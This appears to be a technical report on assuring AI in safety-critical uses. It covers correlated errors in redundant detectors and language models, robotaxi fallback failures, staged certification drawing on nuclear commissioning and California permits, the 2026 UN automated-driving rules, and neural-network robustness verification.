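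These rates are for single moments and all kinds of objects, including partly hidden ones, so they cannot replace an on-site test. The laser detector was also a trained model, and a scanner that reacts to any solid object might share fewer misses with the camera detector. Even in this study, the laser detector found most of the nearby objects that the camera detector missed.

Sensors can also fail together because of faults in how their data is handled after measurement. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays the data before the system combines it. If the camera and the scanner both send their data through one overloaded computer, the brake command can come too late even when a worker is clearly visible to both. The scanner is most useful if it has its own power supply and a direct connection to the brake, in line with the principle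 of separation used in nuclear safety.

### Using one model to check another

A second trained detector would be easier to add than a new sensor, and some AI tasks are so complex that only another AI system can check the result. But both systems could fail for the same reason, which is known as a common-cause failure. Much of the recent evidence on shared errors comes from language models, which researchers can easily compare on the same questions.

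Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether programs written by language models fail independently, as Knight and Leveson had done with programs written by students. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was below 30 percent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 23 models, also found that voting helped, although the failures clustered in a few recurring kinds of bug.

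*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far errors coincide when models make forecasts. A standard formula converts the correlation between their errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The correlation between copies of one model was 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten different models were equivalent to about 2.2.

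Better models may not make errors easier to recognise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which affects setups where one model judges another's work. A stronger checker may therefore find fewer of the remaining errors than its test score suggests. In a theoretical analysis, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes conditions in which retraining on the same data hardly reduces joint failures, and only more data will. For example, if no training image shows a person under a tarpaulin, five versions of the detector may all miss such a person.

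Exact correlations between models' errors deserve some caution because, according to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), they depend on which models researchers compare and which questions they count as hard. When all the models are alike, a shared blind spot looks like a hard question. Similarly, if two camera detectors both miss a worker in steam, testers may conclude that he was undetectable, although a laser scanner or a human might have detected him.

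A second detector can still be useful if the vehicle slows down whenever the two disagree, much as the Swedish railway signals turn red. When both report an empty road, the developers can be only a little more confident that it is empty than they would be with one detector.

### When the fallback does the harm

Detecting a problem helps only if the system's response is safe. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise later explained that this happened because the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

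Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports the engineering firm Exponent's findings. The car dragged the woman while moving towards the side of the road, its planned fallback after a side impact. For a frontal impact, it would have stopped where it was. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but an error in its position kept the software from recognising this. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs until the car stopped, and the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked her. Exponent found no fault in the sensors or the maintenance.

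The Cruise car's fallback depended on the same perception that had just failed. To choose between stopping and pulling over, the software had to identify what the car had hit, where the person was and which lane the car was in, and it got all three wrong. A rule that needs less information would have been safer, such as staying still after any collision with a person or an unidentified object until someone has checked. The crash led California to suspend Cruise's driverless permits.

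A self-driving car can also cause problems by staying still. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo also acknowledges that the requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion.

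Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Some robotaxis also blocked one another, as Stanford CIS noted, so staff might have had to free them in the right order. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one person waited 53 minutes for an answer. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

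Requesting help from staff is a sensible fallback when one car can't determine how to proceed, but the power cut left many cars in that state at once. Suppose ten staff can each answer one request a minute, for a total of 600 an hour. If 900 requests arrive each hour, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after two hours a new request takes an hour to reach the front. A test with a single car would never show this delay, so the hazard analysis should treat the whole fleet as the system that can fail.

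ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a power cut, so that cars need not request help at dark signals. This removes the bottleneck, but also a human check. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that the cars can manage without that check, though Waymo does not say how many of those crossings its staff had confirmed.

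Stopping is a poor fallback where a stationary vehicle creates a new hazard, such as in a fast lane, in a tunnel with a fire, or on a road that ambulances need. The alternative is to keep operating with reduced function. Yang and Wang distinguish a system that stops from one that switches to a backup and one that continues with less capability, such as a car that slows down and keeps a larger distance from other vehicles.

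On the site vehicle, reduced function could mean driving at a quarter of normal speed to the next lay-by. If the vehicle normally needs four metres to stop, it would then need between 25 centimetres and one metre, depending on how much of the distance comes from reaction time. At that speed, the laser scanner and a soft bumper with a contact switch could protect people even if the detector had failed completely. The developers might plan several fallbacks:

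| Situation | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and scanner disagree on a quiet road | Stop and wait | A stationary vehicle blocks nobody |
| Detector fails on the fire engines' access road | Creep to the next lay-by | Stopping could delay a fire engine |
| The vehicle touches something | Stay still until a worker has looked | A person may be underneath |
| Power fails across the site | Every vehicle creeps to its nearest lay-by without asking | Requests would swamp the control room |

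Each added fallback gives the software another chance to select the wrong one. The selection should therefore depend on simple signals, such as a contact switch or a position on a fixed map, and developers have to test the fallbacks as thoroughly as normal driving.

### What a human supervisor can add

Many AI systems rely on a person as the last fallback. Adelard distinguishes systems that act only on a person's command, systems that need approval for important decisions, and systems that a person watches and can interrupt. It considers approval the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, with direct command for more critical ones.

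Direct command and approval are both too slow for the site vehicle's brake. At 18 kilometres per hour, the vehicle covers five metres a second. If a supervisor at a screen needs two seconds to notice a worker and press a button, the vehicle travels ten metres before it begins to brake.

Another weakness of watching and interrupting is that few people could stay alert long enough to catch a rare miss. With ten encounters a day and one miss in 1,000, a supervisor would see the detector miss someone about once in 100 days. The operator in Uber's test car did not stay alert. Adelard explains that users who see a system succeed on easy cases tend to trust it on hard ones too. Frequent false alarms reduce trust instead, and people learn to ignore even the genuine alarm.

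People are a better safeguard when they have time and can recognise the error. An engineer who checks an AI system's reading of weld inspection images can look again, order another scan or ask a colleague. But if the system overlooks a crack and reports a sound weld, there may be no sign of a mistake, and the engineer will find it only by examining the image independently. This requires the skill to do the job without AI, which people may lose if the AI normally does it for them.

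Adelard also considers the reverse arrangement, in which the person decides and the AI raises an alert if it disagrees. This could catch slips in monotonous work, and if the AI failed, the person's decision would still stand. The benefit shrinks if people become less careful because they expect the AI to catch their mistakes.

### Which uses of AI the functional safety rules allow

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety from 2024, matches types of AI to uses by asking two questions. One is how close the AI is to the safety function:

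| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the site |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety function | The detector commands the brake |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety function | A model writes part of the brake software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner sends the vehicle past the canteen at noon, so it has to brake more often |
| D | Unable to affect the safety function | A separate model schedules battery charging |

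Levels A and B each split further depending on whether the AI can lead to automatic decisions. At level A, for example, a model that only diagnoses faults in the brake system needs less scrutiny than one that decides when to brake.

The other question is how well engineers can assess the technology. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a decision tree small enough for them to read every branch. In class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can name the properties the AI needs and find methods to achieve and check them. Class III covers AI for which engineers cannot identify such properties and methods.

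The technical report then combines the two answers. Class II needs additional measures, such as evidence about the training data, testing and monitors. For class III, the report identifies no suitable set of methods at levels A to C. That leaves only level D, where separation prevents the AI from affecting safety. The same model can therefore be acceptable for scheduling but not for braking.

The technical report only gives guidance, which its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn into requirements. The draft of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for class II. Much will depend on how assessors distinguish class II from class III, because two teams could disagree about whether the available methods are good enough for a deep neural network.

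The site vehicle's detector is at level A and, if assessors accept the methods for checking it, in class II. The developers could try to move it to level C by making the laser scanner the safety function, so that the detector would only reduce how often the scanner has to act. But if they take no credit for the detector, the scanner has to meet the limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters by itself, and it misses one person in 100. They would need a scanner that misses people a hundredth as often, or a vehicle slow enough for its bumper to meet the limit instead.

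## How is permission to operate granted in stages?

The site vehicle needs about 30,000 encounters with people to support its safety claim, but it can't have them in ordinary working conditions until it has permission to operate. Regulators can address this problem through staged certification, granting permission in steps, each dependent on evidence from the step before. While they know little about a system, they limit how many people it can harm and how badly, and they widen the permission as the evidence grows. Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the Gaps*, a white paper on the safety of complex AI-controlled machines, describes the aim as keeping residual risk acceptable despite the uncertainty while working to reduce it.

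The nuclear site might use these stages:

| Stage | What limits the harm | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed yard | Only dummies cross the vehicle's path | 300 staged approaches without a failure |
| 2. Normal route, operator on board | The operator can brake | 3,000 encounters, with an explanation for every intervention |
| 3. Driverless at a quarter of normal speed | Short stopping distance, soft bumper | 3,000 encounters without contact |
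| 4. Driverless at normal speed on quiet roads | Few people nearby | 10,000 encounters without a failure to brake |
| 5. Whole site | Laser scanner, speed limit | Yearly review |

Suppose the detector is ten times worse than the limit and misses one person in 1,000. The 3,000 encounters in stage 2 would have a 95 percent chance of revealing this, with about three failures expected. Without stages, the developers would need about as many failures to learn the same thing, but those failures would happen at full speed with nobody on board to brake.

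### A reactor's route to full power

Under the traditional American procedure for nuclear plants, a company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary design and a study of the site. It then needs an operating licence, based on the final design, before it may load fuel. Britain has one site licence with conditions attached, and the nuclear regulator, ONR, can set hold points, which are stages of the work that the company may not pass without ONR's consent.

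Commissioning, the testing of a newly built nuclear plant before it enters regular service, starts without fuel. Engineers fill the cooling system, pressurise it and heat it to operating temperature using friction from its pumps. A leak at this point would release hot water but no radioactive material. They then load the fuel, start the chain reaction and measure the reactor's behaviour at up to about 5 percent of full power.

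Running a reactor at low power limits the possible harm because it leaves little decay heat. One hour after shutdown, a 3,000-megawatt reactor that has run at 5 percent power for a week gives off about 1.2 megawatts, by the approximation used for Fukushima. After a year at full power, it would give off about 30 megawatts at the same point. After the low-power stage, operators raise the power in steps, often to 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. They test the plant at each step, sometimes by shutting down the turbine.

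The Vogtle 3 nuclear reactor in Georgia received permission to load fuel in August 2022. In January 2023, before the first chain reaction, testers found a cooling-system pipe that vibrated too much, and the owners delayed startup to fix it. The reactor reached full power at the end of May and entered commercial service two months later.

These tests produce strong evidence from few trials, because engineers have calculated in advance what each instrument should show. If a control rod slows the chain reaction less than predicted, something is wrong with the reactor or the theory, even though nothing has failed. The site vehicle's developers could do something similar by writing down, before each stage, how far away the detector should first report a person in daylight, at dusk and in rain. A person reported at 12 metres instead of the predicted 30 would then count as a warning, even if the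 vehicle stopped in time.

Regulators also have to account for ageing equipment and new knowledge after they grant permission. Operators of British nuclear plants review their whole safety case every ten years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission grants 40-year licences, which operators can extend by 20 years at a time, and relies on continuous inspection instead of a ten-yearly review.

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, is considering permitting AI in stages that apply to the technology as a whole. Adelard's route map for ONR begins with systems that cannot disturb a safety function, such as a model that predicts when a part will need replacing. It then moves to systems whose mistakes conventional equipment can catch, then to systems that are hard to monitor but have a safe state, and finally to tightly restricted safety-critical uses. The timetable allows one to two years of research before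 the first approvals for uses that need only modest reliability, and it places AI in control rooms in a third phase, three to ten years away. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the industry was still early in the first phase.

Ten years of reliable performance from a maintenance model would be almost no evidence of how often a detector misses people. The methods for checking data and the inspectors' experience do carry over, and the route map is mainly a plan for building up both.

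### What a clean record can justify

In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety from Past Safe Operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) express the intuition behind staging mathematically, using driverless cars as their example. They conclude that the intuition is largely sound in the right circumstances, and that people who rely on it can calculate how much confidence it justifies.

A simplified version shows how the argument works. Before operation begins, assessors have confidence θ that the system is so good that it will practically never fail. If they are wrong, it fails in each encounter with some unknown probability q. After t encounters without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next n is

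(1 − θ)(1 − q)ᵗ[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ᵗ]

Nobody knows q, so the assessors use whichever value makes the result worst. If q were large, the system would probably have failed already. If it were tiny, the system would probably get through the next stage as well. The worst value lies in between, and with θ at 90 percent it gives these limits:

| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of a failure during it |
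|---|---|
| A tenth of the clean record so far | 0.4% |
| Equal to the clean record | 2.6% |
| Four times the clean record | 5.5% |
| Ten times the clean record | 7.3% |

Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior knowledge would put the second figure at 50 percent. The result depends only on how long the next stage is relative to the record so far. If every stage is ten times as long as all the earlier ones together, no stage is safer than the one before. A cautious regulator would instead let total exposure double at each stage.

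The first stage has no clean record behind it, and the limit is 10 percent however short the stage is. The argument therefore cannot justify starting operation, so people need some other protection at the beginning, such as an operator on board.

The calculation also assumes that θ rests on real evidence, that somebody notices every failure, and that q stays the same. The last assumption is the hardest to square with staging, because regulators widen permission partly to let a system operate in new conditions, where its clean record may be very weak evidence of its safety.

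### One hundred patients in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

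In the first stage, a physician can stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it, which is the protection the staged argument needs. If the AI makes no errors in the 100 cases in this stage, its true error rate could still be almost 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before anyone reviewed it. If the AI has still made no errors after 500 patients, the upper limit on its error rate falls to 0.6 percent.

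The second stage is four times as long as the first, so according to the table, the chance of at least one error during it could be as high as 5.5 percent. But that figure assumes 90 percent prior confidence that the AI practically never errs, which would be hard to defend for a new medical product. The count also depends on the physicians, because if they tend to agree with whatever the AI proposes, a clean record partly measures their agreement.

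Weekly sampling is a much weaker check. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week with an error rate of 0.6 percent, and a physician reviews 20 of them. Each week's sample would have only about an 11 percent chance of including any of the six errors. The physician would need about nine weeks on average to find the first one, and by then the AI would have written more than 50 wrong prescriptions.

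A stage with few patients can also miss rare cases. If one patient in 200 has an allergy that the questionnaire does not cover, there is a 61 percent chance that none of the first 100 patients has such an allergy, and an 8 percent chance that none of the first 500 does.

The pilot is still reasonable for acne, mostly because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from unforeseen errors. The same numbers of patients would be far too small for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

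### A driverless car in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits for driverless cars:

| Permit | Who can take over | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver | Tests under controlled conditions, driver training, insurance |
| Driverless testing | Nobody in the car | 50,000 test miles with a driver, a safety case, a plan for dealing with police and fire crews |
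| Deployment | Nobody in the car | 50,000 driverless test miles, a safety case, proof that the car stays within its operational design domain |

The DMV proposed the mileage minimums in an April 2025 revision, which it has since adopted. Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

In the first stage, safety depends on the test driver. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the revised definition says the driver must watch the surroundings, the vehicle's responses and the automated system, and take over immediately when necessary. The death in Tempe happened at this stage, with an inattentive test driver, so a test driver limits harm only if somebody checks that the driver is paying attention. When a company moves from testing to deployment, the requirements for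 its remote drivers and assistants stay the same under California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text*.

The minimum of 50,000 miles filters out bad systems but is too short to show that a system is safe. With no injury crash over that distance, the true rate could still be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. A typical human driver would have an 83 percent chance of covering the distance without an injury crash. The decision to grant permission therefore has to rest mostly on the safety case, and the miles mainly test whether its predictions hold on real streets.

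### How Cruise lost its permit

On 10 August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although the city's fire department had objected that robotaxis got in the way of its crews. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

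After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October, the DMV went further and, on 24 October, immediately suspended the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the video they first saw ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so the suspension moved it back to the first stage. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

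The DMV could suspend the permits without proving a failure rate. One severe crash showed that the software could select a dangerous fallback, and the dispute over the video cast doubt on all the other evidence the company had supplied. Staged permission relies on the developer's records, so a regulator who can no longer trust those records has little reason to leave the permission in place.

The DMV's new rules also let it restrict a fleet's size, its speed, and the areas and weather it can operate in, without suspending the permit. This makes it easier for the DMV to act early, since a regulator whose only option is to shut a company down may wait too long to do so.

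### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (Connected Automated Driving: *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk.

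The company's first duty is to run a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities that covers development, production and operation. Internal and external auditors examine this system regularly. The second duty is to provide a safety case for the vehicle. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, the draft sets no numerical performance limits and prescribes no technology.

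Evidence for the safety case must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several of the relevant paragraphs. Assessors check whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" supports the claims, so a company may use simulation to fill a gap in its road tests if it can justify doing so. The company must choose and explain a measure of coverage and a target. Its tests must include conditions at and beyond the edge of the operational design domain.

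Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in taking this to mean that miles driven are not evidence, because driving on real roads is one of the required kinds of testing. Coverage also depends on which conditions somebody thought to include. The quoted text specifies "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions", which leaves unforeseeable ones to the last duty, monitoring in service.

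Companies must monitor their vehicles in operation, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what they learn to update their hazard analysis. The vehicles must record the data needed for this. When an automated car cannot continue, it must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", usually a stop. Companies must report a failure to reach that condition, but the draft text did not require a report when a car reached it in an unsafe place, according to an April 2026 proposal from the engineering society SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This gap is troubling after San Francisco's power cut, because a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station could count as a success. The European Commission has since proposed that companies also prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures.

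### One text, two legal effects

The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties with partly different members. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, including the European Union's members, Britain and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
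|---|---|---|
| **Treaty** | 1958 | 1998 |
| **Start** | About 30 January 2027 | When each country passes its own rules |
| **Effect** | Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals | No mutual recognition |

The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the parties that took part in the June vote were unanimous, so objections on that scale would be surprising.

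Under the 1998 agreement, countries should start a domestic process to adopt the rules, but a country that concludes it cannot adopt them must explain why in writing. The US road safety agency NHTSA describes this procedure in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not turn the rules into binding regulations, partly because American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective.

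The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, raised a similar concern. It objected that the comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" had no baseline and no method for showing that a system meets it. Two approval authorities could judge the same safety case differently, and under mutual recognition every country that applies the regulation would accept the more lenient decision. A guidance document is meant to make their judgements more consistent, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Experts have also begun to discuss systems in which one AI model does the whole driving task. Japan, in a paper GlobalAutoRegs summarises, pointed out that the cause of an accident is difficult to find in such a system.

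China chose a binding national standard, released in August 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it covers cars whether or not they need a driver ready to take over. It also requires simulation, field and road tests. China's delegate told the UN experts in January that the standard builds on their draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). More detail should make assessors more likely to agree, but it can also write a test into law before anyone knows whether it is the right one.

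### A failure that appeared in service

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. By then, its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations by late November, at least five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars. All had received a further update by 17 November, but the district still recorded a violation after that date.

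Everyone knew that cars must stop for school buses, but Waymo's developers had not found the circumstances in which their cars would drive on. No child was hurt, so the violations did not appear in the company's crash statistics, which looked excellent throughout. Much of the evidence came from cameras on the buses, and neither Waymo nor the regulator owned those cameras. Monitoring a system in service works better when outsiders can contribute evidence.

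The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and the company declined. The request was a sensible way to move back one stage. Pausing for a few hours a day would have prevented most encounters with school buses, and the service could have run the rest of the time until the fix was shown to work.

### When an update should send a system back

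Under a long-standing rule, the owner of an American nuclear plant may modify it without prior approval unless the change could, for example, more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or create a type of accident that the safety analysis does not cover. The rule works for a new pump because engineers can trace what the pump affects. They usually cannot trace the effects of retraining a model, so a sensible default is to send a retrained system back a stage unless its developers can show why it should not go back.

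For the site vehicle, the rule might look like this:

| Change | Return to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New display in the control room | No earlier stage | It cannot affect the brake |
| Lower threshold for reporting a person | Current stage, after replaying recordings | The parameters are unchanged, and the main effect is more stops |
| Retrained detector | Stage 2, operator on board | Any output may have changed |
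| New camera, or a trailer behind the vehicle | Stage 1, closed yard | The images or the stopping distance have changed |

The developers can shorten the repeat by running the new detector in the background while the old one controls the brake. If the two agree about braking in all of 30,000 encounters, the developers can be 95 percent confident that they differ in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. If the old version had only just met its limit, the new one could still fail twice as often as allowed. With only 3,000 encounters, the two could differ in up to one encounter in 1,000. Old recordings can supply the encounters quickly, but only if the developers did not use them to train the new detector.

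Returning a system to an earlier stage after every update discourages repairs. A company that would lose six months of permission by fixing a rare fault may prefer to leave the fault alone. Regulators can reduce this incentive by letting companies release urgent fixes immediately under temporary restrictions, such as a lower speed, until the new version has its own record. The UN rules leave part of the question open. A May 2026 list of items for later work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "system updates and thresholds".

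### Objections to learning in public

Staging makes members of the public part of a test that most of them never agreed to. Supporters answer that waiting also leads to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled the introduction of driverless cars and found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers usually saves more lives over time than waiting for nearly perfect ones. But their argument applies to cars that are already safer than human drivers, and in the early stages nobody knows whether the cars are. The better reply is that early stages should add little risk for people nearby, which depends on attentive operators, low speeds and the right to stop a trial.

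Commercial pressure is harder to answer. Companies that have spent billions need the next permit, and a regulator that has approved four stages may find it awkward to refuse the fifth. A company can also hide failures by restarting its count. Suppose the site vehicle has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 encounters, and its owner may restart the count after each failure without explanation. The vehicle will eventually complete 30,000 clean encounters in a row, after about 190,000 encounters on average, and its file will then look perfect. Regulators can prevent this by fixing the criteria before a stage begins and requiring the whole record, including every failed attempt.

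Some events will not occur during any stage. Fukushima Daiichi passed its commissioning tests and ran for 40 years before the tsunami. Other failures occur only because operations expand, such as the queue of requests to Waymo's remote staff during San Francisco's power cut. A simulation of a thousand simultaneous requests could have revealed that queue in advance.

Near misses provide some warning, because they are more common than accidents. The European Commission tested measures of how close cars came to crashing on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, in work that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Given a random crash and a random normal drive, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88 percent of the time. This measure would not have helped with the school buses, which the cars passed without coming close to hitting anyone.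 Protection against failures that produce no near misses has to be built into the design before the first stage begins.

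## What can a robustness requirement specify and prove?

Before the site vehicle enters the closed yard, its developers have to specify which changes in conditions its detector must withstand. The requirement "The system shall be robust" is useless because no test could show that a detector had failed it. If the detector works in light fog but fails in thick fog, the developers and their critics could disagree about whether it meets the requirement.

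### Five parts of a testable requirement

A testable requirement names the property that must hold, the range of changes under which it must hold, a measure, a threshold, and what the system does outside the range. For the detector, it might read:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Property | The detector reports a person in the vehicle's path at least 15 metres away |
| Range | Light above 50 lux, visibility above 60 metres, rain up to 5 millimetres an hour, dirt on up to 5 percent of the lens, people who stand, crouch or are half hidden |
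| Measure | Share of staged approaches in which the detector reports the person too late, at the worst end of each condition |
| Threshold | Below one in 1,000 for each condition, with 95 percent confidence |
| Outside the range | The vehicle slows to a quarter of normal speed within two seconds and creeps to the next lay-by |

The threshold assumes that the laser scanner catches at least nine in ten of the people the detector misses, which brings the pair to the site's limit of one in 10,000. Testing at the worst end of each condition matters because months of clear weather would hide the failures in fog if results were averaged over the whole range.

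Each of the five conditions needs about 3,000 approaches without a failure, or 15,000 in all. At one approach a minute, that takes 250 hours. Testing the ten pairs of conditions, such as rain in poor light, would take another 500 hours. The developers can shorten the testing by narrowing the range, but then the vehicle will spend more time driving slowly to lay-bys.

The last row works only if the vehicle's environment monitors detect when it has left the range. To deal with dirt on the lens, the developers might paint a pattern on the bonnet that should always be visible to the camera, or have someone clean the lens before every trip.

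### Local robustness

Fog is hard to define mathematically, but small changes to an image are not. A classifier f is locally robust at an image x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers often measure size by the largest change to any single colour value, so ε = 2/255 lets every value in the image shift by up to two steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Another common measure is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With this measure, ε limits the combined change across the whole image.

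An object detector also has to place boxes around objects. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a suitable property, which requires that under every allowed change to the input, the detector still reports the same object with enough confidence in at least one box.

There are too many possible changes to test them all. A colour image of only 52 × 52 pixels has 8,112 values, and if each may shift by up to two grey levels either way, the number of possible images has 5,671 digits. Researchers therefore use two main kinds of proof.

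### Computing bounds through the network

The first kind of proof calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. A toy detector with two inputs shows how:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂

It reports a person when the score is above zero. For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.6. Suppose each input may change by up to 0.1. Then h₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and h₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The score is at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so no allowed change can stop it from reporting a person.

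If the inputs may change by 0.2, the same calculation gives a lowest score of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the proof fails even though the detector is still safe. The calculation combined the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single input produces both.

Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the score equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. Otherwise h₂ is zero and the score equals x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. The score is positive in both cases, so the proof succeeds.

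The best verifiers combine bounds with this kind of splitting, a method called branch and bound. Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce over a billion cases. A verifier may therefore run out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample (an allowed change that breaks the property).

### Adding noise on purpose

The second kind of proof, randomized smoothing, treats the network as a black box. The system makes many copies of each image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the network's most common answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. The answer is certain to stay the same for any change whose Euclidean length is below

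R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.33, and R is about 1.16.

On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, noise of 0.5 is very strong, but the guarantee it provides is small. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them moves each value by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is three quarters of one grey level. A change of the same length could take one colour value from zero to full brightness, but it could not turn a single black pixel white.

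The system can only estimate pA from samples, so the guarantee is statistical. If it gives the same answer on all 299 noisy copies of an input, pA is above 0.99 with 95 percent confidence. The same result on ten times as many copies would raise that bound to 0.999, but would increase R by only a third, to about 1.55.

Smoothing is also slow, because its guarantee applies to the vote, which the vehicle has to repeat for every image. An earlier smoothing method for object detectors ran the network 2,000 times per image, according to *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust. At ten images a second, the site vehicle would need 20,000 runs a second.

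### What verifiers could prove in 2026

In the main part of the 2026 verification competition, 13 tools worked on 3,373 problems with limited time for each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of them. That figure reveals little about cameras, because almost a third of the problems concerned small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Some of its other results were:

| Task | Network | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
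|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Detect objects in 52 × 52 images | Cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
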